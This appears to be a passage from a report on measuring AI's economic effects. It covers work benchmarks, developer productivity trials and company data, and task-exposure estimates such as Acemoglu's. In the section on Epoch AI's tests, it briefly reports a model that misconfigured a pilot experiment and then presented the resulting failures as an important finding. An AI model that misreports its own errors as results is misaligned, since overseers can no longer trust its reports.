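How long a project takes a person is a poor guide to whether a model can do it, because the projects are so varied. Current models can't transcribe a piece of music or playtest a game, which a professional can do fairly quickly. Models finish some digital art and programming projects in minutes, though such work can take a person many hours. Longer tasks may still be harder within a single kind of work, but 38 successes spread over 23 categories are too few to test that. A design studio that wants a forecast should therefore sort its projects by kind of work and software before looking at hours.

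### GDPval, APEX-Agents and JobBench

OpenAI's GDPval covers the nine industries that contribute most to US output. Experts in 44 occupations wrote its 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a price quotation for medical equipment or compiling a report on an insurance claim from two investigators' notes. Other experts compare the model's work with a human expert's and choose the better one or declare a tie. The 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro consists of 60% wins and 14% ties. Graders preferred the human's work in the other 26%, so the model won more than twice as often as it lost on these tasks.

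APEX-Agents comes from Mercor, a company that hires experts to produce data for AI developers. Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its 480 tasks. Each task comes with a folder that includes duplicate files, half-finished projects and documents about other clients, so the agent has to find what it needs. Mercor used language models to make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham don't know how far this moved the tasks from ordinary work.

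To choose its tasks, *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead started from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated their duties by how much they would like to hand them over to AI. One GDPval task for reporters is to edit an article from a prepared packet of sources, while the JobBench task is to check several years of water-quality data against official guidance, identify the communities most at risk and assemble the material for a story. Grading is strict about reasoning, because criteria are linked in chains and a chain earns marks only if the work meets every criterion in it. But JobBench kept only tasks on which various agents, between them, had met more than 90% of the requirements, so it contains almost nothing that is beyond every current agent.

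| Test | Source of tasks | Average human time | Grading | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Completed freelance projects | 29 hours | People compare with a professional's work | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) |
| GDPval | Experts in 44 occupations | 7 hours | People compare with an expert's work | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Bankers, consultants and lawyers | 2 hours | AI checks a list of facts | 30% (Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
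| JobBench | Duties that workers want to delegate | – | AI checks chains of criteria | 45.9% (Opus 4.7, 2026) |

The scores in the table come from models of different ages, so they can't be used to rank the tests by difficulty. Scores also depend on the scaffold. On JobBench, GPT-5.4 scored 38.9% in Codex, 34.6% in OpenCode and 33.1% in OpenClaw.

The gap between 74% and 4% remains when the same model takes both tests. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest effort setting and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index at medium effort. Brand and Burnham point to the index's longer projects and to the models' weakness with images, sound and video. The July results count against project length as an explanation, since longer projects in the index were no harder than shorter ones.

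The second explanation is more convincing. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, which the model can deliver as text, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The Remote Labor Index requires animations, 3D models and music, so agents have to operate specialist software and look at or listen to the result. They also had poor tools for this. Photoshop and Fusion 360 don't run on Linux, which the testers used, so agents had to use free alternatives. In one scaffold, they depended on a separate video generator that often garbled written text.

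Models are getting better at using software, which has been a weakness. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half the time. Part of the gap between the two kinds of work could therefore close quickly.

### What 100% would mean

People don't always score 100% on these tests, so a model's score doesn't show how far it is from human performance. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave people and models the same 100 office tasks, which averaged 2.3 hours of human work. Code marked the results, adding points for each requirement met and deducting points for damage the user would have to repair. The best model scored 17.9 and the people scored 27.8, which puts the model at about 64% of the human level. Judged by its score alone, the model might seem able to do less than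 a fifth of the work. The study tested mainly Chinese models and none of the leading American ones.

The choice of tasks can matter even more. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval and another broad test, Agents' Last Exam, for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. They argue that expensive models will matter most in a few fields, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, and their own 206 tasks come from 11 such fields. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. The scores are low partly because safety filters blocked some work in biology and cybersecurity, and because the law and finance tasks give no partial credit by default.

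Kan and colleagues have a good reason for their choice if the goal is to help a chip designer decide which model to buy. A test that leaves out government and property is less useful for predicting what will happen to office work in general. Neither 19% in November nor 74% in February can represent "professional work" without a list of the tasks included.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In their February review, Brand and Burnham concluded that progress on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index would come with real usefulness, but that even very high scores wouldn't mean AI could do whole professions. All three tests give the model one set of instructions and grade one set of results. Real assignments usually involve questions, feedback, changed requirements and company policies that aren't in the brief.

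Epoch AI then ran a test with more of that context. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular tasks from their own organisation, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. In October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but staff would have rejected or sent back their work on every task.

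In its pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the systems it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the systems' abilities. The report's main conclusion came from this setup mistake, and meeting most of the other requirements wouldn't have made up for that. In a design task, Fable 5.1 crammed far too much into one chart, even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's style.

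A model can score 65% and still complete almost no tasks without correction, so that score doesn't mean AI is two-thirds of the way to doing the job. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and the model meets each one independently. If it has a 65% chance of meeting each requirement, it almost never completes the whole task. At 90% it does so 12% of the time, and at 98% it does so 67% of the time. The share of work that needs no correction can stay near zero for years and then rise quickly, so a forecaster should track it separately from the average score.

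Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing solved tasks keeps the test useful for comparing models but lowers the average score, so the score will understate how much of Epoch AI's work can be automated.

In the November follow-up by Hong, the four models tested alongside Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the employee standard. Staff at a single research organisation wrote the tasks and judged the results in both rounds, and another employer might have a lower standard. Of these tests, the two rounds are still the closest to a manager's decision about whether to use a piece of work.

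### Which occupations the tests cover

Even a reliable score may have little to do with the occupation a forecaster cares about. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) sampled about 10,000 of the 72,342 tasks in 43 agent benchmarks and used a language model to match them to the US government's catalogue of occupations. Human annotators checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model on about 90% of them.

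The tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Other fields get very little attention, although much of their work takes place on computers:

| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Benchmarks cover skills just as unevenly. Most of their tasks involve finding information or working with computers, skills that together account for less than 5% of employment when each occupation is weighted by how much it relies on them. Almost none of the tasks involve dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. Wang and colleagues think developers favour fields where they can state a task easily and check the answer automatically.

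GDPval covered the most of the 43 benchmarks, with 47.8% of the fields of work and 58.5% of the skills. These percentages overstate coverage, because a field counts as covered if it has a single task. The Remote Labor Index covered 21.7% of the fields, but Wang and colleagues could analyse only nine of its public projects, so the full set probably covers more.

Forecasters have few test results for the work of managers and lawyers, and general progress in AI is a weak substitute for them. APEX-Agents covers some legal work, but researching a point of law from a folder of documents is a small part of a corporate lawyer's job.

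### What a forecaster can conclude from a score

Based on Fable 5's result, a design studio that gave the agent 100 commissions like those in the Remote Labor Index, with complete briefs and the same generous setup, could expect clients to accept roughly 12 to 21 of the results without changes. It couldn't conclude that the agent would do 16% of its work by hours or revenue, because the projects that AI completes may be shorter or cheaper than average. The studio's own checking would also take longer or miss more, because it wouldn't have a professional's finished version for comparison, as the evaluators did.

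The firm that sells market reports has less evidence to rely on. Its work resembles the research and writing in GDPval, where the top-scoring model in February 2026 matched or beat the expert on about three tasks in four. But the firm's analysts also search through messy folders, as in APEX-Agents, where the best score at the time was 30%. Epoch AI's staff also wouldn't have accepted any of the newer models' work unchanged. An 80% range for the share of AI drafts that clients would accept without rewriting might be 15% to 75%. That is too wide for planning, so a trial on 40 of the firm's own reports would be more useful than any published score.

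A test score gives at most an upper limit on how much of one part of a job an agent could do. Suppose self-contained projects take up 60% of a designer's time and an agent completes 15.8% of them acceptably. If those projects are of average length, the agent could take over about 9% of her week, minus the time spent checking its work. Even an agent that scored 100% would leave her the other 40% of her week. Brand and Burnham expect agents with near-perfect scores to change such jobs as coding agents have changed programming, with workers spending less time on execution and more on planning, delegating and checking.

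Mazeika and colleagues suggest that a high score could mean more than that. An agent that could do all of today's remote work, without special training on the test, would probably have general skills that let it learn new jobs as they appear. No calculator or earlier machine could do this. The argument is plausible, but the projects in the index exclude client contact and teamwork, so even a perfect score would leave those skills untested. A forecast that AI will replace designers needs evidence about that excluded work and about demand for designers. Demand is already shifting on Upwork, according to OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*.

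## Measuring time saved in trials and in companies

Tests of finished work can show whether a client would accept what an AI produces. They can't show how much time a firm saves, because they leave out the time people spend briefing the AI, waiting for it and correcting its mistakes. Uplift, the change in a worker's speed or output caused by having AI, accounts for that time. To measure uplift, researchers have to estimate what the same people would have done without AI.

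### Why uplift needs a comparison

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their output within twelve months. The measure was pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a gain of 109% in a simple before-and-after comparison.

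In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used the company's records on 802 developers to estimate how much of this gain AI caused. They compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is a 46% gain, which leaves about half the growth (on a logarithmic scale) unexplained. The rest could come from pressure to meet the target, or from effects of AI that reached everyone at once.

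Two stricter methods, which compared AI users only with developers who had not yet started using AI, gave gains of about 14% and 18%. Neither gain was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Even so, estimates from the same records range from 14% to 109%, depending on the comparison.

Evidence on uplift comes in several kinds, from strongest to weakest:

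1. **Randomised trials.** Chance decides which people or tasks can use AI, so other differences between the groups should average out.
2. **Company records with a comparison group.** Analysts compare users with non-users over the same period, but keen or busy people may be the ones who choose to use AI.
3. **Simple before-and-after records.** These credit AI with everything else that changed in the meantime.
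4. **Estimates from usage logs.** A model reads the record of a session and guesses how long the work would have taken a person without AI.
5. **Self-reports.** Workers make that guess about themselves.

This order assumes that people follow the study's rules, which has become a problem for trials.

Studies also differ in whether they report time saved or increased speed. If AI cuts the time for a task by 18%, the worker becomes 22% faster (1 ÷ 0.82), and an 80% cut makes her five times as fast. Confusing the two measures can change a result a lot. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites a 55.8% productivity increase in a trial of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) lists what appears to be the same result as a 56% time saving, which would make the developers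 2.3 times as fast instead of 1.56 times.

### METR's two trials

Most early trials found productivity gains. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* summarises three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which access to AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26% and less experienced developers gained more. According to He and colleagues, less experienced workers also gained the most in studies of customer support and writing.

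Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of a 2025 METR trial in which 16 open-source developers did 246 tasks on mature projects where they had an average of five years' experience. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers overestimated AI's benefit by 40 percentage points on average, so they believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

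Those tools are now old. In August 2025 METR (2026) started a second trial with newer ones, and it reported the results in February 2026. The data cover 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 developers from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) presents the data as a sign that newer models speed developers up materially, but in its fuller account METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The returning developers had also had months to learn the tools, which may explain part of their improvement.

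METR thinks the true saving was larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Their choices can bias the result. In an invented example, five developers each have 20 tasks that would take five hours apiece without AI.

1. For four of them, AI saves 5% of the time on 14 tasks and 60% on the other six. Their 100 hours of work falls to 78.5, a saving of 21.5%. The fifth uses agents for nearly everything and saves 50%. The true average saving is 27%.
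2. The fifth developer refuses to join, because the study would make him do about half his tasks by hand. The average saving among the other four is 21.5%.
3. Those four don't submit the six tasks on which AI helps most, in case chance assigns them to the group without AI. On the tasks that remain, the saving is 5%.
4. Some developers abandon tasks that turn out to be unexpectedly long when they can't use AI. If this lowers the average time of the finished tasks without AI from 5 hours to 4.75, the measured saving is zero.

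METR saw each of these things happen. A growing share of developers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were withholding some tasks. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to refuse.

This argument assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up, which the first trial gives reason to doubt. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) checked this using METR's published data. Before each task was assigned, the developer had predicted how long it would take with and without AI. On tasks where developers expected AI to save at least an hour, AI reduced the time taken by 12%, compared with 5% on the others. Their predictions were of some use, then, though TFD gives no intervals and chose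 the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference.

Over all the data, TFD found a 6% saving. The estimate rises to about 20% if half the tasks and developers were missing and would have looked like the best cases in the data. These assumptions were chosen to produce a large saving, so 20% is better treated as an optimistic estimate for late 2025 than as a central one. But the calculation can't account for developers who run several agents at once, because METR's design gave people one task at a time. Some also found it hard to report their hours because they did other work while an agent ran.

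### Coding agents in two companies

Company records cover far more people and newer agents, but nobody randomised who used the agents. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the week of 5 January 2026. They used the output of engineers who never adopted either tool to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without them. Over the next 16 weeks, the adopters merged 24% more than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

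As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation with a made-up start date in October 2025 and found an effect close to zero (−1.1%), so the adopters hadn't already been pulling ahead. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is what agents added to older AI tools. The gain over working without AI may be larger.

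The same engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used the agents on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use them. A firm shouldn't expect that gain from telling everyone to use agents daily, because in weeks when engineers have more coding to do, they have more reasons to use the agents and more code to merge. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat the result as an association and disclose that they work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

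In the company that set out to double its output, the quarter of users who relied most on AI roughly tripled their pull requests, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase could be due to chance. METR's first trial also used mature projects, so the age of the code may be one reason the studies disagree.

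Some of the company's extra output depended on less human review. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Multiplying the comment shares by the monthly totals shows that the number of pull requests per developer with a human comment rose only from about 8 to 9, while the total more than doubled. Automated reviewers covered most of the rest.

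It is unclear whether this does harm. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to undo or fix, but a much larger dataset suggests otherwise. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports data to May 2026 from the software vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster. These figures describe trends and can't establish that AI caused them. He and colleagues studied a company that was unusually well prepared for AI, and they regard its results as an upper bound for the industry. A forecast for an ordinary firm should therefore include some extra repair work.

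### Estimates from usage logs

Conversation logs cost little to analyze and cover many occupations, so they are attractive where there are few trials. In November 2025 Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI, and how long it took with AI. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that AI saved about 80% of that time. The estimated savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports.

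To test these estimates, Anthropic gave Claude 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. Claude's estimates correlated with the actual times at 0.46 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.67 for developers who knew the projects. Claude tended to overestimate how long short tasks took and underestimate how long long ones did. The test covered only programming, so it provides weak support for the estimates in medicine or law.

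The logs omit two things that matter more than these errors: the time people spend checking and finishing the work outside the chat, and the work for which they never open Claude. Suppose an analyst gives Claude tasks that would have filled half of her 40-hour week. An 80% saving cuts those 20 hours to 4. If she then spends 6 hours checking and finishing the results, the whole week's work takes her 30 hours. She has saved 25% of her time and is 1.33 times as fast, instead of the five times implied by the 80% saving.

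METR (2026) applied a similar method to 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its own technical staff in January 2026. Estimated time savings per person ranged from 1.5 times to 13 times. The person with the highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. METR treats these numbers as soft upper limits. In most of the 34 cases where a person also estimated the time without AI, the model's estimate was higher than the person's. METR found that people had used Claude for work they would otherwise have skipped. In one sample of eight pull requests, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time.

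Epoch AI adapted the method to public code from 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, the contributors produced code that would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from about 1% in late 2025. No unaided engineer could do that much in a day, so the figure is good evidence that AI increased how much code some people produce. It doesn't show that the contributors would have chosen to write the same code by hand, or that the code was worth writing.

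### More code and more value

When AI speeds up some tasks, people do more of them, including tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR (2026) therefore separates three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the work people did before they had it. Uplift on new tasks is how much faster AI makes the work they choose now. Uplift in value is how much more their output is worth with AI, and it lies between the other two if people divide their time sensibly.

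In METR's example, an engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents, which take an hour each, and half writing pull requests, which take five hours each. AI cuts the time for a pull request to one hour and doesn't change the time for a document. She still splits her day equally, so she writes 4 documents a day, as before, and 4 pull requests instead of 0.8.

- Her old work would now take 4.8 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 67%.
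- Her new work would have taken 24 hours without AI instead of 8, an uplift of 200%.
- If the value of her day is √(documents × pull requests), it rises from √3.2 to √16, an uplift of 124%.

Log estimates measure uplift on new tasks, so they give the highest of the three figures.

Counting code has the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In one of its examples, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that greatly reduced one kind of error. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on them, so they weren't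 worth four years of salary.

Under METR's formula, eight times as much code with no increase in other work would multiply value by √8, or about 2.8. If half of that code were padding or features that nobody needed, useful code would have grown fourfold and value would have doubled. The formula is only an illustration, but it shows how code can grow eightfold while useful output grows much less. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, which limits what further increases in code can achieve.

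Statements about how much code AI writes are even less informative about time saved. According to *Vibe Coding*, Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. That share could be the same whether engineers save most of their day or spend it correcting the AI's code.

### What workers and companies report

Large surveys tend to measure how many people use AI and how they feel about it. Google's 2025 DORA survey of software teams found that 90% of respondents used AI and most felt it made them more productive. *Vibe Coding* compares the survey with Faros AI's records, which showed a steep rise in the time spent reviewing code. Both can be true, because the person who writes the code gets the benefit while a colleague does the extra reviewing. Adding up the gains that individuals report would then overstate the gain to the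 company.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers, from February to April 2026, and asked about value and speed separately. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. Three differently worded questions about value gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's three kinds of uplift would predict this gap if people think of their new tasks when asked about speed.

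Even the value figures may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the gap between felt and measured speed in the 2025 trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two value questions. It could see public work from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

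AI companies' surveys of their own staff have similar weaknesses. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised its staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR recommends also asking managers or productivity researchers, because they see more than one person's work.

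### Combining the sources

Before comparing these results, a forecaster should convert them to the same unit. In the table, 1 means no change:

| Source | What it measured | Multiple | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial, early 2025 | Speed on assigned tasks | 0.84 | Old tools |
| METR's second trial, new developers | Speed on assigned tasks | 1.04 | Missing people and tasks, probably too low |
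| METR's second trial, returning developers | Speed on assigned tasks | 1.22 | The same, and only ten people |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues, early 2026 | Merged pull requests | 1.24 | Users chose to adopt; they already had older AI tools |
| He and colleagues, April 2026 | Pull requests written | 1.46 | Users chose to adopt; less human review |
| METR's survey, early 2026 | Reported value | 1.4–2 | People overestimate their gains |
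| METR's session logs, January 2026 | Speed on tasks done with AI | 1.5–13 | Leaves out other work |
| Anthropic's conversation logs, November 2025 | Speed on tasks done with AI | 5 | Leaves out other work and outside checking |
| Anthropic's code count, mid-2026 | Lines of code merged | 8 | Measures volume |

The rows measure different things, so averaging the column would be a mistake. The central estimate should come from the studies with a comparison group, whose results for recent tools range from 1.04 to 1.46. The logs and self-reports are more useful for setting upper limits and for finding which kinds of task AI speeds up most.

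For software engineers who regularly used agents in early 2026, a reasonable central estimate is about 30% more merged work, with an 80% range of 5% to 70%. If 60% of a firm's engineers are regular users and the rest gain nothing, the firm's average gain is 18%. The forecaster should then subtract the time spent on extra reviewing and repairs, unless the firm accepts less human review.

Models have improved since April, which is a reason to raise the upper end of the range, but a forecaster shouldn't raise the estimated uplift in proportion to benchmark scores or time horizons. He and colleagues found no clear extra gain among AI users after any of three major model releases. However, few developers were still working without AI, so the test could have missed a real effect. In their data, output rose with how much a developer had used AI, so a firm's gains may depend on practice as well as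 on the latest model.

Nearly all of these studies concern programmers, so forecasts for other occupations need wider ranges. For the analyst with the 40-hour week, the 25% saving depends on a guess that she spends 6 hours checking and finishing Claude's work. If she spends 16 hours on it, she saves nothing. Her employer can measure those hours in a small trial. Until it does, its forecast should include the possibility that she saves no time.

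## Moving from automated tasks to jobs and the economy

To estimate AI's effect on a whole economy from productivity gains in a few occupations, economists list the tasks people do at work, estimate how many AI could speed up and how much that would save, and multiply the two. Depending on the inputs, this method gives estimates of extra productivity over ten years that range from less than 1% to more than 10%. Forecasting jobs also requires assumptions about what firms and their customers do with the savings.

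### Scoring exposure

Most of these estimates begin with O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, used a version with 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. For each task, raters judged whether a language model could cut the time a person needs by at least half without lowering the quality, and chose one of three labels:

- **E0:** it could not.
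- **E1:** it could, using a chatbot alone.
- **E2:** a chatbot alone could not, but additional software built around the model could.

Each occupation then gets three scores. The lowest, α, counts only E1 tasks. The middle score, β, adds E2 tasks at half weight, because someone has to invest in the extra software. The highest, ζ, counts E1 and E2 tasks equally. Tasks that O*NET lists as core to the occupation count twice as much as supplemental ones.

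An invented occupation has eight core tasks with a weight of 2 each and four supplemental tasks with a weight of 1 each, so the total weight is 20. Raters label two core tasks and one supplemental task E1, for a weight of 5. They label four core tasks and one supplemental task E2, for a weight of 9. This makes α 25%, β 48% and ζ 70%, and a journalist could report any of the three as the share of the job exposed to AI.

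Across all occupations, α averaged 14%, β 30% to 34% and ζ 46% to 55%, depending on whether people or GPT-4 did the rating. On the β measure, 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed. Better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed.

The ratings are rough. People and GPT-4 chose the same label only about two-thirds of the time. The human raters knew language models well but mostly didn't work in the occupations they rated. A task counts only if AI could at least halve the time it takes, so a 45% saving is ignored and a task AI could do in seconds counts the same as one it could do in half the time. The scores also don't reflect how many hours a worker spends on each task, and Eloundou and colleagues concede that the scores rank barbers as surprisingly exposed.

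A newer approach replaces the single judgement with a simulation. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a worker who does a task with a chatbot's help. The model lists each step, how long the step normally takes and how much time the chatbot saves. By this measure, workers in 46.6% of occupations could save substantial time on at least half their tasks. In 2023, human raters found only 2.3% of occupations where a chatbot alone could do this for more than half the tasks. Better models probably explain much of the increase, but the methods differ, and a language model may overestimate how useful a chatbot is.

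### Why exposure is neither use nor replacement

People don't yet use AI for most of the tasks it could speed up. Wan and colleagues compared their results with Anthropic's usage statistics and found little use of Claude for 79.4% of the exposed tasks. Apart from physical work and other things a chatbot can't do, the main obstacles were privacy rules and company systems that the chatbot couldn't access. Workers may also be using other companies' models, so total AI use may be higher.

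*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) found AI use on at least 75% of tasks in only 0.4% of occupations, based on about 790,000 work-related conversations matched to O*NET tasks. Anthropic had earlier estimated 4%. The 0.4% figure is too low for today because the conversations came from a free service and many involved models as old as GPT-3.5.

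The use of AI in a job doesn't imply that it will replace the workers, either. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives several reasons why an occupation can survive even when AI can do many of its tasks. Customers may want to deal with a person, an institution may need someone to be accountable, or lower costs may increase demand so much that employment grows.

Employment can rise or fall at the same exposure score, depending on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. Suppose AI lets each designer produce 15% more and competition passes the whole saving to clients, so prices fall by 13%. The elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price. If it is 1.5, clients buy 23% more design and employment rises by 7%, but if it is 0.5, they buy only 7% more and employment falls by 7%.

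### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds that the gain for the whole economy equals the share of tasks affected times the average cost saving on those tasks. His result is for total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that produce it. The calculation has three steps:

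- Affected share: 19.9% of work exposed × 23% of it worth automating within ten years = 4.6%
- Cost saving: 27% of labour cost × labour's 53.5% share of total cost = 14.4%
- Gain over ten years: 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

The 19.9% comes from the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision that estimated how often a company would save money by automating an exposed task. The 27% is the average result of two early trials, one of writing and one of customer support. Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is probably too high, because the trials covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and he lowers the figure to about 0.53% to allow for harder ones. The effect on GDP is somewhat larger, at roughly 0.9% to 1.6% over the decade, because higher productivity also attracts investment.

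Because the formula is a product, doubling any input doubles the answer. The important question is therefore which input could be furthest from its true value. The table changes them one at a time:

| Input | Acemoglu's value | Alternative | Ten-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of work | 19.9% | 40% | 1.3% |
| Share of exposed work worth automating | 23% | 80% | 2.3% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 50% | 1.2% |
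| All three | – | – | 8.6% |

The share worth automating matters most and has the weakest basis. The 23% estimate comes from computer vision, which in 2023 often meant building and maintaining a custom system for one company, while a language model can do thousands of tasks for the price of a subscription. The usage data also suggest that 23% is too low for a ten-year forecast. If 79.4% of exposed tasks show little use of Claude, about 21% already show more. Use by some workers is far less than adoption across the economy, but it would be surprising if the share worth automating stayed near a fifth until the mid-2030s.

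There is less reason to raise Acemoglu's 27% labour saving. The central estimate from the uplift studies is that programmers produce 30% more merged work with AI, which means each piece takes 23% less time. The 23% is an average over all their coding, so the saving on the tasks they give to AI is larger. But programming is probably the occupation that current AI helps most.

If 40% of work is exposed, half of that is automated and the labour saving is 30%, the gain is about 3%. An 80% range for the next ten years might be 1% to 10%. The range is wide because all the inputs are uncertain and may well be wrong in the same direction, since better models would raise exposure, adoption and savings together.

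### Why other estimates are higher

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework but projects a gain of about 1.5% by 2035. It treats about 40% of the economy as exposed to AI, twice Acemoglu's share, and bases the pace of adoption on how quickly firms adopted the commercial web and cloud computing.

Anthropic's November 2025 estimate is much higher. The company studied 100,000 conversations, put the average time saving at about 80%, and concluded that the models available then could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for a decade if the whole economy adopted them. With labour at about 60% of costs, this equals about 1.1 points a year of total factor productivity growth, or 11% over ten years, which is about 17 times Acemoglu's figure.

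Putting Anthropic's 80% time saving and a 60% labour share into Acemoglu's formula gives a cost saving of 48% per task, 3.3 times his. To reach 11%, AI would then have to affect 23% of all work, five times his figure. Adoption therefore accounts for more of the gap than the time saving does.

Both of these inputs are on the high side. The analyst who gave Claude half her week's work saved only 50% of the time that work usually took, after counting her six hours of checking. With a 50% saving, the ten-year gain falls from 11% to about 7%. In January 2026 Anthropic lowered its estimate to roughly one percentage point a year after allowing for tasks Claude fails at.

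Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted that AI could enable sustained GDP growth of 10% to 20% a year. Acemoglu's formula can't produce that growth with any inputs. Even if AI affected every task and made all labour free, the formula would give a one-time gain of 53.5%, while ten years of growth at 10% a year increases output by about 160%. Amodei's prediction depends on effects outside the formula, such as AI speeding up scientific discovery or firms being able to add unlimited numbers of AI workers.

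Acemoglu's framework allows for some of this. As *Contra Acemoglu on AI* explains, he lists four ways AI can affect productivity, and automating existing tasks is only one of them. His 0.66% estimate excludes gains from new tasks and products. Leaving them out is defensible in a ten-year forecast, because nobody can count tasks that don't exist yet, but it makes his figure an estimate of cost savings on today's work. AI systems were already producing new mathematics by late 2026, so a forecast to 2036 should include some chance of a large gain from research, though Acemoglu's formula doesn't help estimate it.

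### Bottlenecks

When AI speeds up part of a job, the rest of the job limits the gain. Computer engineers describe this with Amdahl's law, which was originally about how much faster a program runs when several processors share part of its work:

overall speed = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

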